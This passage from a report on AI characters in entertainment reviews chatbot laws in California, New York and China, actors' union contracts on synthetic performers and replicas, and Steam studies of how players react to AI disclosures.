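The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) is the only one of the four with an exemption for games. It exempts a character whose replies are limited to the game, provided that it cannot keep up a conversation about anything else or discuss self-harm, mental health or sexually explicit conduct. Legislators added the exemption late, along with one for smart speakers. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, the bill lost some support because of the late amendments, which also replaced outside audits with self-reporting.

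New York's 2025 definition, in the New York Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700*, covers only software that meets all three of its conditions. California's definition, in SB 243, has no such list. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, it is slightly broader because it does not mention memory or unsolicited questions. The law firm ZwillGen adds that software only needs to be capable of meeting someone's emotional needs, even if its developer did not intend that. The firm therefore thinks SB 243 probably covers most general-purpose language models.

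### The shopkeeper who talks only about her shop

Suppose the studio limits the shopkeeper's conversation to her stock, the town and the player's errands. She asks nothing personal and forgets each player when the session ends, so New York's 2025 law does not cover her. China's measures should not cover her either, because selling goods is not emotional interaction.

The character also appears to qualify for California's exemption, which requires that she "cannot" stray from the game or discuss certain topics. But a persistent player may get her to talk about the player's own divorce, and a court would have to decide whether a character that only sometimes strays still meets that requirement. The studio has a second defence, since she does not remember players and so can hardly sustain a relationship with them. A game about depression could not use the exemption if its live characters discussed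 the plot, because mental health is a forbidden topic even when it is part of the game.

The exemption also gives studios an awkward incentive. If a player tells the shopkeeper that he wants to kill himself, the studio's safest way to keep the exemption is to have her change the subject. It would be better for the game to pause the scene and show a crisis line number, which would offer the player help without having her discuss suicide.

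Governor Hochul signed New York's youth AI chatbot law on 28 October 2026, and LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* identifies it as Senate Bill 9051B. *S. 9051--B* (New York State Senate, 2026) forbids companies to offer 12 "unsafe" features to New York users unless an accepted age check has established that the user is an adult. The first is any output suggesting that the AI is "a real or fictional individual or character that is human, alive", or that it feels human emotions. A shopkeeper in a game is a fictional human character, so on a literal reading a company would break the law by letting an AI shopkeeper greet a 15-year-old. The unsafe features also include flattery, personal opinions and claims of a professional relationship with the user. The shopkeeper's "That coat suits you" could count as flattery, and "I'd take the thicker rope" as a personal opinion.

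News coverage could give a studio the wrong idea of what New York's law covers. Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, describes a ban on suggesting that the chatbot is "a real person", which sounds much narrower than the statute's words about fictional characters. Levy also quotes Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, who says several categories are broadly worded or undefined and asks where "ordinary conversational responsiveness ends". Jim Steyer, the founder of Common Sense Media, praised the law as the strongest of its kind in the country, but his group helped to develop the bill, according to the New York State Senate's *AI Chatbot Ban for Minors Passes Internet & Technology Committee*.

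A studio could argue for a narrower reading. The law is about "companions", and a shopkeeper character's few sentences about rope may not count as "ongoing" responses. The attorney general can issue regulations that settle the point. The studio could also make a constitutional argument. In 2011 the US Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors because games are protected speech, but whether that protection extends to sentences no person wrote is unsettled. The law's list of exempt uses weakens the studio's case. It includes customer service, which does not cover a shopkeeper selling imaginary goods, and technical assistance. The legislators left out games even though California had already written an exemption they could have copied.

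Each violation carries a civil penalty of up to $25,000, so the studio should plan for the literal reading until someone rules it out. It could check players' ages, but a player's own claim to be an adult is not enough. The studio must offer more than one method, including at least one that works without government identification or keeps the player anonymous, and it must delete the data immediately afterwards. It would be cheaper to give players in New York recorded lines by default and turn on live talk only for those who pass an age check. Replacing the character with a talking gull would not help, because a gull is alive, but a vending machine with no feelings or opinions might be allowed.

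### The shopkeeper who asks about the player's life

If the writers want the character to become the player's friend, the studio first needs her actor to sign a new consent form. As a friend, she would remember the player's name, ask how his job interview went and notice when he sounds sad. The current form covers only conversations about the shop, the town and errands.

In California she loses the exemption, and SB 243 then requires the studio to:

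- tell players that she is artificial, if a reasonable person might take her for a human
- maintain a procedure for preventing suicide and self-harm content, which includes referring players to a crisis service, and publish its details online
- warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors
- report crisis referrals to the state each year, starting in July 2027

When a studio knows a player is a minor, it must also say that the character is an AI, remind the player every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and suggestions. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Because the duties to minors depend on what the studio knows, studios have an incentive not to ask players' ages. New York's 2026 law removes that incentive by requiring an age check before a studio can offer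 the features.

In September 2026 Governor Newsom signed another California law, which requires chatbot developers to assess the risks to children, show how they tried to remove those risks and submit to an independent audit, according to Levy. Outside audits, which legislators had cut from SB 243, have returned within a year. The package also limits chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). A studio that relies on SB 243's exemption for games should check whether the newer law has one too.

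In New York, the friendly shopkeeper meets all three conditions for the 2025 law to apply. New York State Senate's *Section 1702 Notifications* (2025) requires a notice that she is not human at the start of a conversation, which need not appear more than once a day, and another every three hours during the conversation. New York State Senate's *Section 1701 Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) also requires a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring players to crisis services. From January, the 2026 law also bars her from asking minors unprompted questions about their feelings, or using personal information they gave her more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session. She could hardly act as a friend without those abilities, so in practice the studio can offer this version only to adults.

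China's measures would probably cover the shopkeeper too, since she remembers a player's troubles and consoles him, which is the sort of care and companionship they describe. According to *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), the law firm City-Yuwa's Japanese translation of the full text, users must register and provide information such as their age and a guardian or emergency contact. Children under 14 need a parent's consent, and parents must be able to block particular characters. Minors may not have a virtual relative or partner, so the shopkeeper could not become a young player's adoptive aunt. If a player's life appears to be in danger, the provider must intervene and contact the guardian or emergency contact.

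The two available accounts of the measures differ on who gets a reminder after every two hours of continuous use. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists the reminder among the steps for users who show signs of dependence, while City-Yuwa's translation puts it in a separate sentence that applies to all users. Since two hours is an ordinary evening's play, a studio should show the reminder to all players.

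The provider must also file a safety assessment with the provincial internet regulator before launch, and app stores must check for it before listing the app. Fines are at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), even when someone comes to harm, but regulators can order a provider to stop the service. Latham & Watkins thinks the measures are unlikely to apply to providers outside China, but a foreign studio that publishes through a Chinese partner or app store will probably still have to comply.

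### Chatbots that imitate real people

An actor consented to the use of her voice for the shopkeeper, but many chatbots outside games have used real people's identities without consent. In August 2025 Reuters reported that Meta's platforms carried dozens of flirtatious chatbots that used the names and likenesses of celebrities, including Taylor Swift and Scarlett Johansson, without their permission. Users had made many of them with Meta's tool, and a Meta employee had made at least three. The bots often insisted they were the real stars. One that imitated a 16-year-old actor produced a realistic shirtless picture of him when asked for a photograph at the beach.

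Meta deleted about a dozen of the bots shortly before the report appeared and blamed weak enforcement of its policies, which banned direct impersonation but allowed celebrity characters labelled as parody. At best, users could learn from the label that they were not talking to the real star. The label did not give Meta the star's permission, and it is doubtful that a bot counts as parody if it flirts in a singer's name without making fun of anything.

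The right of publicity is the main remedy for a celebrity imitated by a chatbot. California's statute covers names and photographs as well as voices, so it can already apply to a bot that only writes text. From January, its new provision on digital replicas should also help against bots with a realistic copied voice or face. In Tennessee, a bot built mainly to reproduce one singer's voice might also count as a forbidden tool, though a general service for making chatbots probably would not. In New York, the 2026 law will ban chatbots that pass themselves off as real humans to minors, even if the celebrity consents, so a star who licensed an official chatbot would still need to keep it away from children there.

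Private people have less legal protection. In 2024 Drew Crecente discovered that someone had made a chatbot on Character.AI, an app for talking with invented personalities, using the name and photograph of his daughter Jennifer, who was murdered in 2006. After the family complained, Character.AI removed the chatbot, saying it broke the company's rules on impersonation. State laws protecting dead people's likenesses would have been of little use. California and New York protect people whose likeness had commercial value when they died or because of their death, and New York has a further rule for professional performers. Tennessee protects everyone, but the right lapses after ten years if the heirs have not used it, and few grieving parents would think to use a child's likeness commercially to keep the right.

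Character.AI's larger changes concerned users' ages. In autumn 2025 it announced that it would stop users under 18 from holding open-ended conversations with its characters, and it and Google later settled several lawsuits over minors' use of chatbots. Neither step requires users who create a character based on a real person to show that the person has consented. A chatbot service could ask for proof of consent when a user enters a real person's name or uploads a photograph, and refuse to publish the character until it receives that proof.

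## Invented performers in film, television and awards

Nobody can sign a consent form for an invented figure like the presenter in *Harbour Nine*. Actors' unions argue that film and television producers who use such a figure still owe something to performers as a group, because performers' work trained the software and a human performer has lost a job. Most of that argument has been about Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated actress.

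### Tilly Norwood

Particle6, a London production studio, released a light-hearted video teaser about Tilly Norwood in July 2025. Hollywood took little notice at first, according to Michigan Public. In September, Particle6's founder, the Dutch actress and comedian Eline van der Velden, suggested at a summit in Zurich that an agency might sign Norwood "in the coming months", according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Refutes the Idea of ‘AI Actors’ Like Tilly Norwood*. Van der Velden had also set up a studio called Xicoia to manage and make money from digital characters. Xicoia planned more than 40 characters, and van der Velden promised stars "who never tire, never age", according to Comics Beat.

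Actors reacted angrily. Van der Velden replied on Instagram that she hoped people would welcome AI as part of "the wider artistic family", alongside theatre, film and painting, and turned off comments on the post (Fortune, 2025). SAG-AFTRA said Norwood was not an actor but a character generated by a program "trained on the work of countless professional performers". It accused her makers of using "stolen performances to put actors out of work".

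The British actors' union Equity made a more specific complaint in October 2025, when it took up the case of Briony Monroe, a Scottish actor who believed that Norwood had her face and mannerisms. Particle6 denied this, saying it had designed Norwood from scratch. Equity's general secretary, Paul Fleming, threatened to help members send companies subject access requests in bulk. Under data protection law, these requests oblige a company to tell people what personal data it holds about them. If Monroe was right, Norwood would be an unauthorised copy of a real person, and the ordinary arguments about consent would apply.

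SAG-AFTRA's objection doesn't depend on the character resembling a particular actor. A generator can make an invented woman cry convincingly because it has learned from recordings of real people, many of them actors. But each actor contributed only a tiny part, and nobody can work out afterwards whose work produced a given expression, so individual consent like the consent the captain's actor gave is not practical. The word "stolen" also goes further than current law. In the Lovo case, the judge dismissed the actors' training claim for lack of detail.

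Defenders of synthetic performers can point out that human actors also learn by watching others and pay nothing for it. This is a better argument against the claim that every use of a trained model is theft than against the worry about jobs. A drama student becomes one more actor, who can take one job at a time, while a studio can put the same synthetic performer into any number of productions at once.

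Deciding who should pay is also difficult in practice. The company that trained the generator benefited from the actors' recordings, but a producer who buys access to it may know nothing about its training. Unions have contracts with producers but seldom with AI companies, which probably explains why they have bargained mainly over the use of synthetic performers.

CP24's *AI actress Tilly Norwood to star in feature film* (2026) reports that no film had cast Norwood by July 2026. Her case is so far better evidence of actors' fears than of lost jobs. Particle6 then announced that it would make a film with her itself. In *Misaligned* she will play an AI that has no life of her own but can access other people's childhoods, which resembles the union's complaint. CBS News' *AI actor Tilly Norwood set to star in first feature film* reports that the studio will employ human directors, writers and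 editors, and that van der Velden said good AI films need "substantial amounts of human craft".

### The 2023 film and television contract

SAG-AFTRA already had a rule on such figures. It won the rule in the 2023 strike against the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which bargains for the studios. SAG-AFTRA's *2023 Theatrical Television MOA* (2023) defines a synthetic performer as a digital asset that meets four conditions:

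1. The producer intends it to look like a real performer, and it does, but nobody can recognise it as any particular one.
2. No human provides its voice.
3. It is not a digital replica.
4. The producer has not hired a human for the role.

The second condition leaves a gap when a producer generates a face but hires a person to voice it. The character does not count as a synthetic performer, so the actor who would have appeared on screen has no claim under this rule.

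A producer who wanted to use a synthetic performer in place of a human had to notify the union and bargain in good faith over "appropriate consideration, if any". The words "if any" meant that the talks could end with no payment. The duty covered only human roles, since studios had long made monsters and talking animals without actors. The union could take a breach to arbitration, but could seek only monetary damages.

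The contract required an individual's consent in one case. If a producer typed a performer's name and a facial feature, such as the eyes, into a generator, and the feature was recognisable in the result, the producer had to bargain with that performer and get their permission. The producer then owed the union no further discussion or payment for that synthetic performer. Read literally, this let a producer license one actor's nose and avoid bargaining with the union over the whole role. The rule awkwardly combined a duty to one person with a duty to performers in general.

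The studios' only promise about training was to meet the union regularly to discuss "appropriate remuneration, if any" for recordings used to train systems that make synthetic performers.

### What the 2026 contract changed

SAG-AFTRA's current contract runs from 1 July 2026 to 30 June 2030. Before the talks, people in the industry expected the union to demand that producers pay into a fund each time they used a synthetic performer, matching what a union member would have earned. They called this the "Tilly Tax". Two studio sources told TheWrap that the idea was a nonstarter because the studios still regarded such use as hypothetical (*SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*).

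Advertisers had already accepted similar terms in the union's 2025 commercials contract. According to DLA Piper, a producer who uses a synthetic performer in a commercial alongside at least one on-camera human principal pays 1.5 session fees plus benefit contributions within 30 days of the first broadcast.

The film studios agreed to a test for using synthetic performers rather than a fee. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) sets out the terms, which union members later ratified. Producers accept a principle "strongly favoring human performances" and state that they do not intend to use a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film. They must show that value over both a live actor and a digital replica. The union gets notice and bargaining on a strict schedule. If a producer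 breaks these promises, the union can seek damages greater than the pay a human would have received.

The comparison with a replica is probably the most useful part of the test. If a producer argues that a stunt is too dangerous for anyone to perform, the union can ask why a replica of a stunt performer would not do, since the replica can do the same stunt and the performer gets paid. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, told TheWrap that there is "very little distinction" in capability between replicas and synthetic performers, and if he is right, few scenes need a synthetic performer.

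The change on damages also matters because breaking the rule would cost a producer little more than following it if the only risk were paying the wages it had saved.

Suppose a studio bound by this contract makes a television series of *Harbour Nine* and wants to generate the presenter's face and voice, as the game does. It notifies the union and explains what the generated presenter adds. "Players already know the face" is a weak reason, because make-up and visual effects could give an actor much the same face. The reason would be stronger if the story revealed that the presenter is a machine, since Crabtree-Ireland cited a character who is "itself synthetic" as an example of the justifications producers offer. He expects the process to take about a month, which the studio would have to fit into its shooting schedule. The remedy he describes is damages, so a studio with a large budget could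 apparently go ahead and risk paying them.

The contract doesn't define "significant additional value", which weakens the test. Critics in the union think studios will push at its limits, and they point out that the union cannot strike over AI until 2030, as RedShark News' *No more strikes?* (2026) reports. The studios wanted the longer, four-year term for stability, and the union agreed once the employers had made it worthwhile, according to SAG-AFTRA's *Summer 2026* (2026). Members ratified the deal on 4 June with 91.42% in favour, but only 19.3% of eligible members voted. The deal also raised pay and began a long-awaited pension merger, so the vote is weak evidence of what actors think of the AI test.

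The new contract also strengthened the rules on copies of real performers.

| Issue | 2023 contract | 2026 contract |
|---|---|---|
| Replica made from ordinary footage, without a scan | Status unclear | Full protection as a replica made on the job |
| Independently created replica | Consent; pay open to negotiation | Consent; at least the day performer rate, plus residuals (payments for reuse) where a human would earn them |
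| Dubbing an actor into another language with a replica | No consent | Consent, for productions that start filming on or after 1 July 2027 |
| Sale of a replica to another company | No specific rule | The producer stays responsible unless the union approves the buyer and the buyer accepts the duties |
| Licensing performances to train AI | Regular meetings about pay | Written notice to the union, and a meeting on request |

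The second row goes further than the game actors' contract, which leaves the price of most independently created replicas to negotiation.

The last row applies only when a producer is paid to license union performances to an unaffiliated company for training a generator that the public can buy. A studio that trains its own private model owes no notice under this clause, and neither does an AI company that collects films without asking anyone. Even when the clause applies, the union gets only a meeting about "remuneration, if any". Jackson Lewis' *AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks* (2026) explains that the screenwriters' union got much the same in its 2026 contract. The original grievance about Norwood, that software learned from actors who were neither asked nor paid, is therefore mostly unresolved in the American contracts.

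### Equity and the refusal to be scanned

In December 2025 Equity, the British actors' union, asked members whether they would refuse digital scanning on set to secure adequate AI protections. The union was renegotiating its agreements with Pact, the trade body for most film and television producers, at the time. Pact's Max Rumney described the talks as constructive overall (Rumney (2025), in *Equity Conducting Indicative Ballot of Members Over AI*). Equity polled 7,746 actors, stunt performers and dancers, according to Screen Daily. Wiggin's *AI in Film and TV* reports that turnout was about 75% and that 99.6% of those who voted said they would refuse scanning.

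The ballot was indicative, so it tested opinion but did not authorise industrial action. It still seems to have worked as a threat. By January 2026 Pact had improved its offer, and Equity was promising a statutory ballot if the final terms fell short, according to BroadwayWorld's *Performers Offered Better AI Protections After Ballot* (2026). Equity could then also cite the American deal, which Fleming called "a clear global minimum standard", according to Wiggin.

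In November 2026 Equity and Pact agreed on a three-year offer that includes collective AI protections for performers in British film and television, according to Creamer's *Equity secures AI protections for performers* (2026). Producers would need permission for each project instead of relying on "blanket consent" to a replica, according to Cedar News' *Actors in UK to get more rights over their 'digital replicas'* (2026). EconoTimes' *UK Equity Members Covered by Pact Film and TV Deals to Vote* (2026), which relays a report in The Guardian, adds that performers would be paid when producers use their replicas. Producers also could not use a replica during a strike if the use requires the performer's consent. Equity recommended that members accept the offer in a vote that ran until 30 November. The agreement would run from January 2027.

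Equity had also asked for informed consent before anyone trains AI on members' performances, but it told members that the offer has no explicit protection of that kind. Refusing to be scanned is a good way for actors to prevent unwanted replicas, because a studio usually needs the actor in front of its cameras to make a detailed copy. But refusing doesn't prevent training, since a company can train a generator on existing films.

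### Sora and the faces of real people

Video generators make it easy to go from inventing a performer to copying a real one, because a user can ask for "a detective" in one prompt and name a film star in the next. OpenAI released Sora 2 in the United States and Canada on 30 September 2025, with an app for sharing the videos. Its rules required living people to opt in before they could appear in videos. Users recorded a short clip of themselves to verify their identity, chose who could put them in videos, and could withdraw permission later.

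The opt-in rule failed almost immediately, when users generated videos with the face and voice of *Breaking Bad* star Bryan Cranston, who had not opted in. Cranston took the matter to SAG-AFTRA, and on 20 October he, the union, OpenAI and several talent agencies issued a joint statement. OpenAI expressed regret for what it called unintentional generations, said it had strengthened its safeguards, and repeated its support for the NO FAKES Act, a federal bill on digital replicas. The statement did not provide for any payment or for outside checks on whether the new safeguards worked.

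OpenAI treated the dead differently. Sora let users depict historical figures. A few days before the Cranston statement, OpenAI paused videos of Martin Luther King Jr. at his estate's request, and it then let representatives of other recently deceased public figures opt out. The opt-out did not protect estates that had not heard of Sora, whereas New York's law on dead performers now makes whoever wants to create a replica responsible for getting consent.

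In December 2025 Disney agreed to license more than 200 of its characters for OpenAI's Sora. The licence excluded actors' faces and voices, which suggests that both companies saw the need for separate consent. In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it was closing Sora, so the most prominent opt-in system for likenesses lasted about half a year. In February SAG-AFTRA had already condemned another generator, Seedance 2.0 from the Chinese company ByteDance, after a realistic clip of Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt spread online. ByteDance was not bound by statements negotiated with OpenAI.

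### Awards

Award organisers can ask entrants how they made their work and withdraw a prize over a false answer. The Indie Game Awards did so in December 2025. Its organisers bar games that used generative AI in development, and when the French studio Sandfall Interactive entered *Clair Obscur: Expedition 33*, its representatives agreed that the game had used none. The game won Game of the Year and Debut Game on 18 December, the same day Sandfall confirmed that it had used AI-generated art in production. Two days later the organisers withdrew both prizes and gave them to *Blue Prince* and *Sorry We're Closed*.

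The art consisted of placeholder textures, the images that cover surfaces in the game, rather than a character. The studio had left a few of them in the released version by mistake and replaced them within days. Many players thought the punishment too harsh for so small a use. The organisers' position is easier to defend on candour, because the entry terms covered all of development and the studio's answer was wrong. But such a broad ban is very hard to enforce. The organisers acted on the studio's own statements, and a studio that said nothing might have kept the prizes.

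Although the game lost its prizes at one event, Sandfall kept the nine, including Game of the Year, that it had won with the same textures a week earlier at The Game Awards, the industry's most-watched ceremony. A jury of media outlets chooses most of the nominees there, so developers have no comparable entry form on which to declare AI use.

In April 2025 the Academy announced that generative AI would "neither help nor harm" a film's chances at the Oscars, and that voters should consider how far a human was at the heart of the creative work. In May 2026 it tightened the rules for the next Oscars. Acting prizes are now open only to roles "demonstrably performed by humans with their consent", and screenplays must have human authors. The Academy may also ask filmmakers for more information about their use of AI. Norwood could not be nominated for acting, but a film starring her could still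 compete for other prizes, such as editing. A performance that software generated from a consenting actor's replica is presumably ineligible too, because the actor did not perform it.

BAFTA, the British academy, publishes separate rulebooks for film, television and games, so a producer has to check the one for the right category and year.

Award questions can cover earlier stages of development than store questions do. Steam no longer asks about placeholder art that players never see, while the Indie Game Awards' ban covers it. The *Harbour Nine* studio is clearly ineligible for those awards because its game has three generated characters. A studio that uses AI only for rough drafts could more easily give a wrong answer in good faith, because whoever fills in the entry form may not know what an artist tried three years earlier. Such a studio should keep a dated list of the tools each team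 used and what happened to the output, and check it before signing the form.

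## How players respond to AI disclosures

Valve and the legislators behind the labelling laws expect audiences to want to know about AI and to use that information. Tim Sweeney expects labels to drive buyers away from good games. These views raise three separate questions: whether players want disclosure, whether the label itself harms a game, and whether players would notice the AI without a label. Evidence on one rarely settles the others. Nearly all of the research covers games with any kind of AI content, and only a little concerns characters.

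### What players say in surveys

Carless's *What do Steam fans really think about AI in games?* reports a survey of about 3,800 Steam players, run between 25 June and 2 July 2026. The earlier figures on how many people read the AI section of a store page come from the same survey. One question asked how players felt about buying games with "any kind of 'we used AI' disclosure" (quoted in Gamereactor). GamesRadar+'s *Survey finds only 31% of Steam users have a problem with AI* gives the results: 23.4% had absolutely no problem with it, 19.6% were fine with it, 25.6% were neutral, 23.3% were not very keen, and 8.1% would not consider such a game. In total, 43% did not mind and 31% objected.

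Carless recruited the respondents through giveaways and describes them as more committed than the typical Steam player. People who enter giveaways may also care more about getting games cheaply than about how studios make them, which would make objections less common in this group.

Quantic Foundry, a research company that studies what motivates gamers, got a far more hostile result in late 2025. In its survey, 85% had a negative attitude to generative AI in video games, and 63% chose the most negative answer. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the surveys asked different questions. Quantic Foundry asked what people thought of generative AI in games, while Carless asked about buying a game that discloses it. Someone who dislikes the technology may still buy *ARC Raiders* because friends are playing it. The samples also differ, since Quantic Foundry draws on people who fill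 in its online questionnaire about their gaming tastes. Neither group is a random sample of players, so neither 31% nor 85% is a reliable estimate of the share of gamers who oppose AI.

In Carless's survey, 56% of respondents thought developers should declare the use of coding assistants such as Claude Code, 8% thought they should not, and the rest did not mind either way. Yet when he asked players to describe the AI use they would accept, they mentioned coding most often, about 239 times, compared with 119 for prototypes and placeholder art. Many players evidently want to be told about AI use they don't object to. That is a better argument for disclosure than any count of people who would boycott a game, and it supports a broader rule than Valve's, which no longer covers such tools.

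In about half of the 2,100 usable written answers, respondents accepted some uses of AI and rejected others. Carless sorted the answers partly with Claude, so the counts are approximate, but they support labels more detailed than yes or no.

Players also doubt that the disclosures are complete. Only 17% believed that developers fully disclose AI-made sound and images, while 25% thought many developers do, 35% some, and 20% few or none.

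### Recommendation rates on Steam

Bazzaz and Cooper collected 508,192 English-language Steam reviews of games released between 2010 and 2025. Of these, 166,745 were for games that disclose generative AI, and the rest were for games that players had tagged as procedurally generated. In procedural generation, software builds levels or worlds from rules that designers write. The researchers chose it as a comparison because players mocked it when *No Man's Sky* came out in 2016 with 18 quintillion mostly dull planets, but many now seek it out.

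Steam asks every reviewer whether they recommend the game. Reviewers recommended the procedurally generated games 86.3% of the time and the games that disclosed AI use 68.4% of the time, but the size of this gap depends heavily on which games and reviewers are included.

| Reviews | AI disclosed | Procedurally generated | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 68.4% | 86.3% | 17.9 |
| Paid games | 78.9% | 86.9% | 8.0 |
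| Free games | 50.1% | 83.1% | 33.0 |
| Early access (sold while unfinished) | 77.8% | 85.8% | 8.0 |
| Full releases | 65.7% | 86.8% | 21.1 |
| Reviewers who had played for at least two hours | 79.5% | 91.0% | 11.5 |
| Action games | 60.3% | 87.8% | 27.5 |
| Simulation games | 73.8% | 75.4% | 1.6 |

Games that disclose AI use are more often free or unfinished, and their reviewers stop playing sooner. Bazzaz and Cooper controlled for these differences in a regression and found that the odds of a recommendation were still 0.63 times as high for AI-disclosing games as for other games. If 87% of reviewers would recommend a paid game without a disclosure, about 81% would recommend it with one. For free games, the odds were multiplied by a further 0.36.

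The researchers report a very narrow margin of error, from 0.62 to 0.64. That is about as narrow as one would get by treating every review as independent, but reviews of the same game tend to agree, so the true uncertainty is probably much larger.

The 50.1% rate for all free games is odd because, in the breakdown by genre, games that Steam files under "Free To Play" do slightly better with an AI disclosure (74.5%) than with procedural generation (73.1%). The 50.1% rate must therefore come from free games filed under other genres, where a few popular titles with angry players could have a large effect. Bazzaz and Cooper checked that the overall gap persists when every game counts equally, but they report no such check for free games.

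Some reviewers gave early access games the benefit of the doubt and treated AI art as a placeholder. People who buy unfinished games don't seem to be more forgiving in general, since procedurally generated games don't score better in early access.

### Weaknesses of the comparison

The larger problem is that the two groups of games differ in much more than their use of AI. Players add the procedural tag, usually to games where generated worlds are part of the fun, whereas developers add the AI label because Valve requires it. The paid games in the procedural group cost $14.70 on average, against $10.23 in the AI group, and the procedural group includes well-known games that their developers have had a decade to improve. Bazzaz and Cooper did not match games on budget, developer experience or release year, and they had no measure of quality apart from the ratings they were trying to explain.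 A beginner's first game would probably get lower ratings than an established favourite whether or not it used AI.

Only 7,834 reviews of AI-disclosing games, or 4.7%, mention AI, and about half of those still recommend the game. Without these reviews, the recommendation rate would rise from 68.4% to about 69.3%. Open complaints about AI therefore explain roughly one point of the nearly 18-point gap in recommendation rates between these games and others. The other 17 points come from reviewers who never mentioned AI. Some of them may have disliked generated art or voices without naming AI as the cause, and others may have been playing a worse game.

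### Care, principle and concealment

Three coders went through 600 reviews that mention AI to find out what players object to. The researchers took the most popular suitable review from each game and chose a sample that was 70% negative, so the themes describe the complaints but don't show how common each one is.

Reviewers complained mainly about a lack of care. They took extra fingers, robotic voices and garbled translations as signs that nobody had checked the work, and some then began to doubt everything else in the game, including parts that people had made. A studio like the one behind *Harbour Nine* should expect this. A player who notices that the presenter's face is generated may decide that the dockworkers' voices are too, so the studio has good reason to mention in its store statement that human actors recorded the other parts.

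Other reviewers objected on principle. One found a free game reasonably fun but voted against it because of its AI art, fearing that larger publishers would take silence as permission. Another thought a game was close to perfect but refused to recommend it because of some AI-generated set dressing. These are the clearest cases of AI use, rather than poor quality, lowering a rating.

Some reviewers were also angry that developers had concealed their use of AI. One developer had declared that AI generated some pictures only as "creative references", and a reviewer pointed to hands with three fingers in the game itself. Another reviewer used the Wayback Machine to show that a developer who claimed to have always been open about AI had not been. Fuller, more accurate disclosure could prevent complaints like these, but it would not satisfy reviewers who object to AI on principle.

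A few reviewers complained that developers used too little AI, for example when one left in bad translations that software could have fixed quickly.

### Two smaller Steam studies

Wiesinger, Pirker and Helic (2026), in *Association between Player Perception and AI Disclosure on Steam*, used a fairer comparison group: unlabelled games from the same store categories, excluding those with very few or very many reviews. They found words connected with the AI debate in negative reviews at a rate of 22.3% for labelled games and 17.2% for unlabelled ones.

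Wiesinger and colleagues resampled the games 10,000 times to see how much that difference depended on which ones were in the sample. The 95% interval runs from 3 points in the opposite direction to 13 points in the observed direction. Because the interval includes zero, the data are compatible with no difference. The researchers acknowledge this in their results but state the finding more confidently in their abstract.

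The interval is wide because only 19 unlabelled games had the 30 negative reviews needed for inclusion, compared with 70 labelled games. The word list also includes words that aren't specific to AI, such as "lazy", "soulless" and "copyright", so a reviewer who called a hand-drawn game lazy would count as an AI critic. Even a clear difference would not have shown much about the label, because players are likely to mention AI more often in games that contain it.

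*AI as a Democratizing Force in Indie Game Development*, by Madanamootoo and Alla, reports a more positive result. The median game that disclosed AI use had 85.9% positive reviews, which they call typical for Steam. That median is based on 86 games. They drew 200 at random from a list of 424 but found review data for fewer than half, because their source covers small and very new games poorly. Those 86 games are therefore likely to be better known than most on the list.

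Their comparison group is worse, with a median of 97.8% positive reviews across 54 games and none below 80%. Madanamootoo and Alla recognise that this group does not represent ordinary games and draw no conclusions from the 11.9-point gap. They therefore have no measured baseline for calling 85.9% typical. As declared in the paper, Madanamootoo co-founded a company that sells AI planning tools to game developers.

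The two studies are not independent, since Madanamootoo and Alla took their lists of games from data that Wiesinger's team published. The 85.9% also does not refute the 68.4% from the larger study. The first figure is the median game's rating and the second pools all reviews, but that does not explain the gap, because the pooled figure for the 86 games is even higher, at 90.0%. The gap comes from the choice of games, since a much larger sample with thousands of obscure and free games will score lower.

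### Sales

Ratings don't show how many people an AI label deters from buying a game, because those people never review it. Burton (2025), in *AI in Games*, tried to measure this effect for the analytics company Game Oracle. He used the number of reviews each game received in its first month, a common stand-in for sales, which Valve does not publish. PC Gamer's *Data analyst finds 'AI stigma' on Steam* gives his results for 9,879 paid games released between January and October 2025. Among games with similar publishers, developer experience and genre, those that disclosed AI received about 53% fewer reviews. AI made no difference for low-quality games, and the drop in reviews was larger for more accomplished developers.

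fragwyz found something similar by a simpler method. Comparing games released in the same month, AI-labelled games reached 100 reviews, or roughly 3,000 sales, at about 55% of the rate of other games. That ratio had not improved in two years.

A small budget is the most likely alternative explanation. A team that cannot afford an artist is more likely to use generated art, and it usually cannot afford advertising either, so its game would sell less even without an AI label. Burton controlled for experience and publisher but apparently not for budget. He estimated that a hidden factor could explain his result only if it nearly tripled the odds that a developer uses AI and also cut reviews by 22%. Those figures look too low, since a factor that cuts reviews by 22% can explain a shortfall of at most 22%. A hidden factor would have to be stronger than he estimated, which helps his case, but a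 lack of marketing money could easily halve a game's sales.

Burton also treats the disclosure as a sign that the developer used AI somewhere, so his figure combines the effect of the label with the effect of the AI content. Digital Citizen's *Steam Games That Disclose AI Use May Sell Far Less* points out that many buyers may never read the disclosure. They may leave after seeing a generated picture at the top of the store page, in which case removing the label would not bring them back.

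### The effect of the label alone

To measure the label's own effect, researchers would need games whose label changed while the game stayed the same. Steam has many, including 80 games from before 2024 in Wiesinger's data whose developers added a disclosure later. Archived store pages often show when the label was added. Comparing a game's sales and reviews in the weeks before and after would come much closer to the label's effect than comparing different games. However, some developers add the label after players have caught them using AI, and the publicity would then cause part of any decline.

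Experiments outside games suggest that people rate work lower when told that AI made it. In *Playing the Imitation Game*, Bazzaz and Cooper (2026) review earlier work and note this effect for news articles, jokes and health information, even when AI did not write them. People sometimes prefer AI pictures when they do not know who made them, but rate them lower once they do.

Telling players that a game uses AI can also improve their experience. In a 2015 experiment by Denisova and Cairns, players who believed that a game used AI to adapt its difficulty to them reported more enjoyment and immersion, although the game had no such feature. The AI's supposed role probably matters, because software that adjusts difficulty has not replaced an artist.

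### Whether players can tell

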